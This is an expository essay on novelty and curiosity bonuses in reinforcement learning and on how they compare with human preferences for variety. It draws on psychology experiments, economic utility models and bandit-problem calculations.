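# Novelty and curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning as encoded preferences for variety

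## What novelty bonuses are and why agents are given them

A novelty bonus is extra reward that a reinforcement-learning program receives for encountering something new, surprising or informative. Designers add it so that the program tries new things and finds solutions it would otherwise miss. Researchers have proposed such bonuses since about 1990, often under the names "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation", and were still publishing new ones in 2026. Taken literally, each bonus also encodes a preference for varied experience over repetitive experience and sets the strength of that preference, although its designers meant it to aid learning, not to describe what anyone enjoys.

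### Agents, states and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making a series of decisions by trial and error. The decision-maker is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard loop, in which the agent takes an *action*, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its picture of the situation and acts again. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and battery level. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this rule to collect more reward over time.

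Most work counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. The agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 350 steps away adds only about 0.03 to the total.

The *task reward* is the reward an agent gets for doing what its designers want, such as one point for winning a game. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that, in the theory, the reward signal can be any bounded function from states to numbers, wherever the numbers come from. Designers can therefore add a bonus without changing the learning algorithm.

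### The exploration problem

An agent improves by detecting which actions led to more reward, so it has nothing to learn from if no reward ever arrives. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested agents with rare rewards in a nine-room maze built in the video game Doom. At each step, the agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It earns one point if it finds a vest within 2,100 steps and zero otherwise, and the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. Until the agent first finds the vest, every attempt scores zero, so it can't tell from its score which attempts came closer.

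Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row, and any wrong press sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that presses at random needs about 1.4 million presses on average. An agent that can see how far it has got, and always heads for a button it has not yet tried, needs at most 175. Each further press in the combination multiplies the random agent's time by roughly four but adds only a few dozen presses for the systematic agent. Mazes are easier than this lock because a wrong turn rarely sends the agent back to the start, but Pathak and colleagues still regard relying on chance to find the goal as futile in all but the simplest environments.

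Random exploration can be slow, and it can also cause many failures. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller had a simulated robot cross a room to a goal on the far side of an obstacle, with two equally good routes around it. Each crash ended the run. Under random actions, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the resulting controller found neither route. A robot that almost always followed its current best plan found one route and crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs. Thrun and Moller then added a second neural network that estimated where the robot's model of the room was least accurate, and had the robot alternate between seeking out those places and heading for the goal. It found both routes, with 4,000 crashes in 15,000 runs. The room was small, and the environment returned a graded signal at every position, so this was an easier problem than the Doom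 maze. Thrun and Moller also steered the robot's choice of actions directly rather than through a reward. The same principle still applies to novelty bonuses, because knowledge of what the agent has not yet learned guides exploration better than chance does.

A novelty bonus gives an agent extra reward for reaching new places, so it has something to learn from on nearly every step, even before its first success. In a *Doom* maze, Pathak and colleagues found that an agent with a curiosity bonus needed far fewer steps to reach the goal than one without. They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with only the bonus and no reward from the game, and it learned to get through a significant part of the first level.

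### The general formula and the three families

Nearly all these schemes share one form:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses this formula with a fixed weight β, while *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lets the weight shrink as training goes on. In both, β sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of bonus. With β = 0.1, it will give up a tenth of a unit. Caron and colleagues add that the formula can also be read as a constraint, under which the agent earns as much task reward as possible while collecting at least a set amount of bonus.

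Most schemes belong to one of three families, which differ in what they reward. A *count-based bonus* shrinks as the number of past visits to a state grows. A *prediction-error bonus* equals the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. An *information bonus* rewards the agent for what it learns from an observation, which designers measure either as *information gain* (how much the observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about how the world works) or as *learning progress* (how much the agent's predictions improve). Some designers combine these approaches. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026), for example, treats rarity and surprise as complementary signals. A related idea, *empowerment*, rewards the agent for being where its actions have the most influence on what happens next, and so rewards novelty only incidentally.

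A robot that can enter any of four rooms might receive a common count-based bonus for entering a room, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of its past visits there.

| Room | Past visits | Count-based bonus | Forecast error | Left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 100 | 0.10 | almost none | nothing |
| Bare store room | 4 | 0.50 | small | little |
| Room with a screen of static | 100 | 0.10 | large | nothing |
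| Workshop with unfamiliar levers | 25 | 0.20 | moderate | much |

A count-based bonus draws the robot to the store room, an information bonus to the workshop, and a prediction-error bonus to the static. The robot can watch the static forever without getting better at predicting it, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*. If the robot counts camera images instead of rooms, each burst of static is a state it has never visited, and Pathak and colleagues note that counting methods then have the same problem.

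Suppose the robot also receives a task reward of 0.2 for every visit to the office, uses the count-based bonus, and treats each visit as a separate choice. With β = 0, it always stays in the office. It first leaves when β exceeds 0.5, because the store room's bonus is then larger than the office's total reward. At β = 1, the store room gives 0.5 and the office 0.3, so the robot visits the store room eight times, until repetition has cut that bonus to 0.29. It then returns to the office, where the bonus also shrinks, and after 28 visits in a row the store room again offers more. The robot therefore alternates, mostly choosing the best option but occasionally leaving it for a change. The trips stop once the store room's count reaches 25, because its bonus is then no more than the 0.2 that the office always gives.

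A prediction-error bonus from the static would not fade in this way. If it stayed at 1, a robot with β = 1 would abandon the office permanently. Caron and colleagues state more generally that a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that if the change persists, the final policy may not be the best one for the task.

A bonus can also fail to produce exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Inspecting loses no evidence, because the agent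 could generate equivalent digits and colours itself. An agent that plays can still listen for the alarm, but no finite silence proves that the alarm will never ring. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with no task reward, every policy that maximises their count-based bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises a standard surprise bonus under discounting, and some policies that maximise certain information-gain rewards also fail to explore. The proofs cover only policies that maximise the bonus perfectly. An agent that is still learning may gather the missing evidence before it reaches such a policy, so the result is a warning about what these bonuses reward and does not predict how any given training run will go.

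### Origins

Programs that look for interesting things are older than the bonus formula. Barto mentions AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used hand-written rules of "interestingness" to direct its search. Today's bonuses descend directly from the work of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), he proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction, so that it would seek out situations the model handled badly. As the model improved there, the reward would shrink and the controller would move on, which is the "boredom" of the title.

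Schmidhuber himself saw that this works poorly in a partly random world, where some predictions never improve and the controller keeps collecting reward for errors it cannot learn from. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) redefined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment", and rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions instead of the errors. He added this bonus to any external reward, which is the general formula with β equal to 1. In an artificial world of 100 states, some random and some predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the reward for error to 1990 and the reward for expected improvement to 1991.

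Others were working on exploration at the same time without the psychological vocabulary. Thrun and Moller list the rules of thumb then in use, which sent the agent to the states it had visited least often, visited least recently, or predicted worst. *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed and compared such rules. It also proved that in various simple environments, with separate states and no randomness, they keep learning time from growing exponentially with the number of states. Thrun distinguished *undirected* exploration, which acts at random, from *directed* exploration, which uses what the agent has recorded about its own experience. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Thrun with this distinction and reports that researchers have generally used it to categorise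 exploration techniques.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The technical literature calls a novelty bonus an *intrinsic reward*, using "intrinsic" in an engineering sense to describe where the reward comes from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it is calculated using only what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no hidden facts about the environment. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) makes a related distinction between signals that apply uniformly to any agent and signals that depend on the particular agent's features. A visit count is the second kind, because two robots in the same room earn different bonuses if only one of them has been there before.

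Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" differently, to describe doing something because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable", a phrase Barto quotes. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom does it out of interest and the other for the grade. Plainer words for this contrast are *terminal*, wanted for its own sake, and *instrumental*, wanted because it helps to get something else.

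Either sense can apply without the other. A human referee could give a robot one point for each new room, and the reward would come from outside the robot but favour novelty just as strongly. Conversely, a robot might train for months on a bonus it computed itself, then stay in the office and ignore the store room once the bonus stopped. The boundary between inside and outside is also loose. Barto observes that in an animal every reward signal arises within the nervous system, including the one that follows a pat on the head. He prefers a continuum, ordered by how directly the rewarded behaviour serves survival and reproduction, with play and curiosity at the indirect end. On this view, human boredom, too, may have begun as an evolved aid.

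Designers add a novelty bonus because they want the task done and exploration helps. The formula doesn't encode that purpose. It adds the bonus to the total just as it adds the task reward, so a perfect maximiser of that total would sacrifice the task for novelty whenever β made the trade worthwhile. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real agent acquires such a preference, since training on a reward shapes a policy without copying the reward into it. If an agent does come to pursue novelty as an end, how does it behave? And would that end resemble people's *love of variety*, their preference for a varied set or sequence of goods or experiences over repetition of the best one?

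## What human love of variety consists of

A person whose favourite meal is curry seldom wants it every day, but may drink the same coffee every morning for forty years. Any account of the human love of variety has to cover both habits. A novelty bonus that matched this preference would reward varying the meals but not the coffee.

### Boredom as something people value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks, gave one of the more detailed accounts of the human love of variety in 2009. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, meaning that a future lacking any one of them would lose most of its worth. He used "boredom" to mean a lasting wish for a small, steady supply of new things, which makes a life of pure repetition look bad even if each repetition is pleasant.

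On Yudkowsky's account, people want variety for its own sake, but the desire began as a means to other ends. Evolution favoured ancestors who tired of what they were doing, because they explored and sometimes found something better. Their descendants enjoy exploring for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control. Yudkowsky did not think every intelligent agent would come to value variety. He thought a machine that wanted only paperclips would keep using the best method it knew for making them and never tire of it.

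Much of the account concerns what counts as doing the same thing again. Playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever is repetition, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky imagined aliens with other standards. Some would find a new shade of pixel refreshing, and would seem to humans to spend eternity doing one thing. Others would tire so easily that they would learn all they wanted to know about humanity from one day of one person's life, and would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

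Human boredom lies between these extremes and, according to Yudkowsky, applies at a middle level of description. Below that level are activities such as breathing, which support everything else a person does but have so few possible variations that repetition is unavoidable. Above it are activities such as thinking, or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, which are part of who a person is. Their general form never changes, but they allow an immense number of different thoughts and discoveries. A scientist who grew bored with learning from evidence and started believing anonymous internet posts instead would lose all the variety that science offers.

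Yudkowsky argued that a mind could reasonably exempt some levels of its activity from boredom, as people do with breathing. His example was a conscious chess program. Each game seems fresh to it because the opponents and positions are new. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and finds the same routines evaluating every position and sorting the moves. Its games now look repetitive at the level of code, though they still differ at the level of chess.

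Within the middle level, he defined the new as whatever contains something the person can learn but hasn't yet. By this definition, different pixel shades don't help because they teach the player nothing, and a screen of static would not count as new either. But breathing also teaches nothing, so the definition works only together with the exemptions.

Several readers proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored of an activity if it is only a means to something else. Nobody tires of pressing the jump button in *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, because jumping is how the player reaches the end of the level. This rule would cover both breathing and thinking, which otherwise need separate exemptions. But military drone operators, who must watch a screen for long periods, report being bored even though their work has an obvious purpose.

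A definition in terms of learning also depends on memory. One reader remarked that anyone who wants novelty can stay ignorant, because everything will then be new. Suppose someone plays the same level every day and forgets it every night. Each day offers something learnable and not yet learned, but the life as a whole is one day repeated. Yudkowsky considered the idea of escaping boredom by deleting the knowledge that had made everything boring, along with all the memories leading up to it, and regarded this as more or less the end of his own existence. People who share that reaction want variety in their lives, not just input that seems fresh to them. They can also care about variety in other people's lives. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation in which everybody replays the most exciting game ever made looked dull, although he would not be one of the players.

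He was describing how boredom ought to work in the long run. He guessed that the boredom people actually feel responds to cruder cues, such as how predictable, repetitive or effortful something seems. Evidence that people chase shallow novelty would therefore show a gap between what people do and what they would endorse on reflection, but it would not refute him.

### People who repeat happily

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky's concept of boredom was the human one or only his own. He observed that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and status. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

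One participant replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since the people Hanson had in mind do not eat the same food every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. Another said that these people would find life unbearable if it really came close to replaying one level of a video game. A third pointed out that some people enjoy playing the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that an experienced player notices ever finer details, and that friends make unpredictable opponents. Someone else objected that if "novelty" includes watching the same film again, the word has lost its ordinary meaning.

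No two days are identical, so someone who claims that people need novelty can always find some difference and call it the novelty that keeps a person content. The claim can be tested only if someone first decides how large a difference has to be to count as novelty.

Experimental evidence partly supports both sides. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* reports that people who could choose freely among games, with no reward for any choice, repeated games much more often than chance would predict. The paper interprets this as a tendency to practise. Participants also responded to novelty, and repeated games even more when they could request new ones. Hanson is right that people left to themselves repeat a great deal, but this doesn't mean they would be content with repetition alone.

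### What psychologists have found about boredom

*In search of boredom*, a 2023 review by Danckert and Elpidorou, concludes that a need for novelty only partly explains boredom. As evidence for the link, it notes that repetitive tasks usually bore people, and that people who bore easily express a stronger preference for new things. Bored participants also choose change even when it is for the worse, and tend to pick unpleasant stimuli after a run of pleasant ones.

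In the best-known example, researchers left people alone in an empty room with a device that gave electric shocks, and many shocked themselves. Curiosity about what the shock felt like is not a good explanation, because they had already felt it and had said they would pay to avoid another. In follow-up experiments, people shocked themselves more often when bored than when sad.

Another experiment compared an empty room with a room that contained a half-finished Lego puzzle and other activities that participants could see but not touch. People found the second room more boring, even though it offered more to look at. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that participants were disappointed because the Lego had raised their expectations.

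Meaning also matters, independently of novelty. Regular family meals can be meaningful though familiar, while speech in an unknown language may be new but mean nothing to the listener. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom signals a mismatch between how mentally engaged a person is and how engaged they want to be. On this view, people get bored when they have too little left to work out, as with monotony, or when they can't extract anything from what they observe, as with persistent randomness. They stay interested while their predictions keep improving. This is close to Yudkowsky's "learnable and not yet learned", although he was proposing an ideal and the psychologists were describing boredom.

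### Variety in economics

Economists have a compact way to state how much variety is worth. In the *Dixit–Stiglitz utility function*, named after Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz, a consumer with amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of n different goods has utility

U = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Utility here is a number that ranks bundles of goods from worse to better, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Because the power is less than 1, the first units of a good contribute more than later ones, so the consumer gains by spreading a fixed total over many goods. This gain shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because the goods replace one another more easily. Economists often use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), in place of ρ. Spreading a fixed total evenly over n goods, instead of consuming it all as one good, multiplies utility by n^(1/(σ − 1)).

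If a cook has 12 portions of one dish, utility is 12. With three portions each of four dishes, utility is 48 when ρ = 0.5 and about 14 when ρ = 0.9.

More variety usually means less quantity, and Dixit and Stiglitz built the function to study this trade-off. Suppose that preparing each new dish uses up one portion's worth of ingredients, so that a cook who makes n dishes has 12 − n portions to serve. When ρ = 0.5, the best choice is six dishes with one portion of each, for a utility of 36. When ρ = 0.9, the best choice is 11 portions of a single dish. The second cook also loves variety in the sense of the formula, but not enough to give up a portion for a second dish.

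The parameter ρ therefore plays a similar role to the weight β on a novelty bonus. As a description of a person, though, the function leaves out a lot. It depends only on total amounts, so a week of curry followed by a week of soup is worth as much as alternating them. It also treats every pair of goods as equally different. As in the example of the pixel-counting aliens, this wrongly implies that two mugs in different shades of blue add as much variety as a mug and a bicycle.

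Another problem with reading the function as psychology is that economists commonly apply it to a whole market, as if one "representative consumer" did all the buying. If ten people have different favourite dishes and each eats only their own favourite, the representative consumer eats ten dishes and appears to love variety, although none of the ten people does.

### Variety for its own sake and variety with another cause

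A single shopper's purchases can also vary without anyone wanting variety. A household may buy three breakfast cereals because each of its three members likes a different one. A customer may switch brands because the usual one has sold out or a rival is cheaper that week.

McAlister and Pessemier's (1982) taxonomy of varied behaviour, in *Variety Seeking Behavior*, separates *derived* variety, which follows from other needs or changed circumstances, from *direct* variety, which people seek for its own sake. One way to tell them apart is to remove the other need or circumstance and see whether the behaviour continues. If the usual brand is back on the shelf at its usual price and the customer still switches between brands, derived variety no longer explains the behaviour.

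*Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, a thesis on food choice, notes that few empirical studies had distinguished variety-seeking from derived variety in their analysis, and that many results credited to variety-seeking may partly reflect derived variety. The same problem arises with machines. A robot that visits many rooms because it is looking for its charger could have the same record for the first hour as one that would keep visiting them with a full battery and the charger in view.

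### Satiation and recovery

Much direct variety comes from *satiation*, the decline in a person's wish for something after having it recently. Satiation wears off, unlike learning that something is not very good. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, tied satiation to the attributes of goods. For example, someone tired of sweetness after too much sugar gets little relief from a different sweet dessert.

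To illustrate recovery, suppose a diner values curry at 10 and soup at 7 when she has eaten neither lately. Each time she eats a dish, her "recent amount" of that dish goes up by 1, and every recent amount halves overnight. A dish is worth its full value minus 5 times its recent amount.

| Day | Curry is worth | Soup is worth | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | curry |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.0 | curry |
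| 3 | 6.3 | 7.0 | soup |
| 4 | 8.1 | 4.5 | curry |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.8 | curry |
| 6 | 5.8 | 6.4 | soup |

She keeps alternating two days of curry with one of soup for as long as the rule holds. She prefers curry throughout and never learns anything new about either dish. By contrast, the robot with a count-based bonus eventually stopped visiting the store room because visit counts never fall. A preference that includes recovery produces variety indefinitely, even with only two dishes.

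Recovery may be incomplete. A participant in the discussion with Hanson suggested that strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first ones, but that it isn't obvious they keep getting worse. Another concluded that value belongs to the whole sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, not to each strawberry separately. The Dixit–Stiglitz function can't represent this because it ignores order.

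### Infants and middling surprise

Laboratory studies of exploration come closer to the situations in which engineers use novelty bonuses. Researchers can also compare people with machines directly by fitting the same formulas to both. Much of the disagreement among these studies is about whether people are drawn to randomness they can't learn to predict, which is known in machines as the noisy-TV problem.

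In the first experiment of *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012), 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months watched short animations in which a box lifted repeatedly to show either a toy or nothing. The toy appeared nearly every time in some animations, rarely in others, and at random about half the time in the rest. Each animation ended once an eye-tracker detected that the infant had looked away for one second.

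Kidd and colleagues used an idealised learner to measure how surprising each event was to an infant who had seen the earlier ones. The learner first expects both outcomes equally, then updates on what it sees. After n lifts of which k showed the toy, it gives the toy a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next lift. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in *bits*. After four toys in a row, a fifth toy has probability 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a surprise of 2.58 bits.

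The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event had a probability of roughly 0.42, or about 1.25 bits of surprisal. The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, and the effect had the same U shape but was much larger.

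These results fit the idea that novelty has to be learnable to hold infants' interest, but they don't establish it. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit, close to the amount the infants preferred, yet there is nothing to learn from it. An infant who only liked medium surprise could watch coin tosses indefinitely. Earlier experiments listed in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* also found that infants prefer highly novel things and events that violate their expectations, such as toys that seem to defy gravity.

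### Adults who can choose what to learn

A direct test needs an activity that looks learnable but isn't. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included one in an online game with 382 participants, reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. On each turn, a player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random every time.

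After 15 practice turns with each family, everyone had 250 turns to spend as they liked. Everyone received one dollar regardless of performance. Ten and colleagues told one group to choose whatever they wished, and told the other to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The groups divided their turns as follows.

| Monster family | Free to choose | Told to learn |
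|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature, one distraction | 21% | 19% |
| Two features together | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

The group with a goal spent more time on the random family than on any other. The instructions may have caused this apparent noisy-TV trap, since players asked to learn about all four families have reason to believe that all four can be learned, and to work hardest on the one that is going badly. The group without a goal gave the random family about a quarter of its turns, as expected by chance, and favoured the easiest family. Nearly three in ten of this group still mastered all three learnable families without being asked to.

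Ten and colleagues then asked what each player's choices had responded to. They gave each family a score,

score = a × recent success rate + b × recent learning progress

where the success rate covers the last 15 guesses in that family and learning progress is the change from the earlier to the later part of those 15. The weights a and b differ from player to player. This model fitted better than success alone or progress alone for more than 70% of players, whichever instructions they had received.

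The weights also predicted who got stuck on the random family. Players who mainly sought out families where they failed often moved there increasingly from about turn 80, while players who mainly followed learning progress moved there less. Among the progress-followers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the failure-seekers. Sensitivity to learning progress therefore protects people from getting stuck on randomness, but people have it to very different degrees.

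In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found a similar mixture in a task where participants moved freely among several environments. People stayed longer in an environment while they were learning from it. When they left, they chose the next one partly by how much they expected to learn there and partly by how new it looked.

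### Searching a partly random world

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, got a less favorable result with a harder task. They built an environment of 61 states, each shown as an image with three buttons below it. Six states formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back to the start. At the fourth step of the path, one button led to a set of 50 other states. In each of those, two buttons led to another of the 50 at random, and the third returned to the path. None of the 50 contained a reward.

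Participants knew that the environment held three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and they had to reach a goal five times. The experimenters arranged the probabilities so that in practice each person always found the same goal. It was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19, and 4 francs for 17. After the first success, the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a more valuable goal, while the 4-franc group already had the best one.

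The 2-franc group searched the longest. It kept returning to the random region, and its searches did not get shorter between the second round and the fifth, although a searcher who valued only information would have been losing interest by then. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region after finding the best prize available. Poor memory for the layout does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants drew the entire path from the traps to the last step before the goal when asked for a map at the end.

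Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of the participants' choices. One rewarded novelty, defined narrowly as how rarely a state had been seen, one rewarded surprise, one rewarded information gain, and one had no exploration reward. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best described most people, and the information gain model came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

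A taste for rarely seen states would keep people in the random region, because its 50 images stay novel long after there is nothing left to learn there. Someone who takes 100 steps in the region sees each image only about twice.

The result has limits. Modirshanechi and colleagues present their models, which have about 30 adjustable parameters, as summaries of behaviour and don't claim that the brain computes novelty in this way. Their participants could also act. The researchers compare this to changing channels or scrolling through social media, and distinguish it from staring at static. Most of the search was for money, so it was at least partly instrumental. Only the 17 members of the 4-franc group explored with no monetary purpose.

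An earlier experiment in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) found that novelty guided people's search before they had encountered any reward, while surprise affected how fast they learned. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes a study by Gershman and Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid half the time and a new one, in a setting where new options had paid only 20% of the time. They picked the new one in more than 40% of trials.

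Some experiments favour learning progress and others favour novelty. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, suggest that both can be right, because the best way to explore depends on the environment and people may adapt to theirs. In their simulations, agents that sought information gain were usually best at discovering all the states and learning how they connected, while those that sought novelty were usually best at visiting the states evenly, which helps if the environment might change. A mixture of the two did nearly as well as possible on every measure.

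Ten and colleagues also gave players feedback after every guess, so players could see a lack of progress within a few turns, whereas participants wandering among 50 images received no such signal. People seem to avoid randomness when they can tell they are not making progress, and to be much more vulnerable to it when each new image might be the one before a prize. Persistent randomness may still become boring over longer periods, as Danckert and Elpidorou claim, since five rounds of a paid search may be too few for boredom to outweigh the hope of a better prize.

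### Seven requirements

A novelty bonus that matched human love of variety would have to meet seven requirements. The evidence for them is uneven.

1. Repeats lose value. This rests on evidence. Repetitive tasks reliably bore people, and infants look away from what they can predict.

2. Value returns after a gap. Everyday experience with food and music supports this and models of satiation can include it, but none of the exploration experiments above tested it. For present purposes it is an argument from common observation.

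3. Sameness is judged at the right grain. A new shade of pixel is too small a difference, and "it is all just living" is too coarse a description. This rests on argument, and behaviour fits it imperfectly: the 50 random images differed only superficially in what they offered, and people kept going back to them.

4. The new is learnable. The evidence here is mixed. Learning progress influences what people choose and how long they stay, but many still spend time on randomness. As a claim about what people would want on reflection, the requirement rests on Yudkowsky's argument.

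5. A steady amount suffices. People don't want the maximum possible novelty, and their strong tendency to repeat and practise is evidence of that. That they want a trickle which never runs out is an argument, since no experiment lasts long enough to show it.

6. Some things are exempt. Familiar meals with family and absorbing, well-practised activities often don't bore people, which is evidence that exemptions exist. Yudkowsky's rule for which things qualify, the very low-level and the very high-level, is an argument.

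7. Variety is wanted in people's lives, and not only in an observer's input. This rests entirely on argument, chiefly the case of the player who forgets the same game every night. Experiments on exploration cannot test it, because they record only what participants choose to look at.

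## Whether an efficient agent needs to value variety

If every competent agent came to seek variety anyway, designers would not need to write a preference for it into the reward. It is plausible that they all would, because a good agent has to try different actions, and to an observer this looks like a preference for variety.

In each round, an agent can exploit the best known option or explore one that might turn out better. Researchers call this choice the *exploration–exploitation trade-off*. The *value of information* is how much learning something is expected to improve later decisions, judged by the agent's existing goals. An agent that could calculate this value exactly could decide when to explore without any preference for novelty.

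### What one try is worth

Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 every round. Option B gives either 1 every round or 0 every round, and the agent thinks the probability that it gives 1 is 0.4. Trying B once shows which reward it gives.

B pays 0.4 on average, so trying it costs 0.2 compared with taking A. If B turns out to be good, the agent gains 0.4 in every later round. If B is bad, the agent goes back to A and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for each later round. With n rounds left, counting the present one, trying B is worth

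0.16 × (n − 1) − 0.2

| Rounds left | Worth of trying B |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.04 |
| 3 | +0.12 |
| 10 | +1.24 |
| 100 | +15.64 |

With three or more rounds left, the agent should try B immediately, because each round of delay forgoes an expected 0.16. It then stays with one option, A or B, for all remaining rounds, so a run of 100 rounds contains at most one change of option.

Being new is not enough to make an option worth trying. Suppose option C is also untried, but the agent knows that its reward is some fixed amount between 0 and 0.5. Nothing it could learn about C would make it choose C over A, so the information has no value and the agent never tries C.

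An agent with a novelty bonus behaves differently. Suppose an agent with the count-based bonus from the four-room example, with β = 1, has chosen A 100 times and B once, and received a reward of 0 from B. A's total is now 0.7, a reward of 0.6 plus a bonus of 0.1, while B's total is just its bonus of 1. The agent chooses B twice more before B's bonus drops below A's total, and gives up a reward of 0.6 each time to confirm what it already knows. It does this because the bonus for B remains after the first try, even though the value of information has fallen to zero.

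### Many uncertain options

Mathematicians study larger versions of this choice as *bandit problems*, named after the slot machines a gambler chooses among. In the 1970s, John Gittins found an exact solution for an important class of them, in which the options are independent, an option doesn't change while the agent uses another, and the agent discounts later rewards or eventually finishes.

Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that the solution is to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An option's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed reward that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the reward now and trying the option, if it could still switch to the reward later. The best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index.

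The index of option B is easy to work out. Let g be a sure payment per round and γ the discount factor. If the agent tries B, it stays there when B pays 1 and switches to g when B pays 0. The two choices are equally good when

g = 0.4 + 0.6γg, so g = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6γ)

With γ = 0.9, B's index is about 0.87, so the agent tries B even though A's certain reward of 0.6 is higher than B's average of 0.4. A less patient agent with γ = 0.5 gives B an index of 0.57, which is below 0.6, so it never tries B. After one try, B's index stays at 1 or 0.

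Scully and Terenin work through another case, in which an agent can open boxes but may keep only one prize. One open box contains 10. The agent can open either of two closed boxes for a fee of 1 each. The first contains 14 half the time and the second contains 18 one time in five; otherwise they are empty. The second box has the lower average, 3.6 against 7, but the higher index, 13 against 12. Opening it first earns 11.4 on average, and opening the other first earns 11.3. The agent tries for the larger prize first because it can still take the 10 if the box is empty, and it stops after two boxes at most. An observer might wrongly conclude that it enjoys long shots.

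The agent can also stop exploring before it learns which option is better. For example, B could instead be a coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, with the agent initially considering every probability of heads equally likely. With γ = 0.9 and A still paying 0.6, the best policy is to flip the coin once and, if it lands tails, never flip it again. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the agent has a 10% chance of giving it up after the first flip and never learning that it pays more than A on average.

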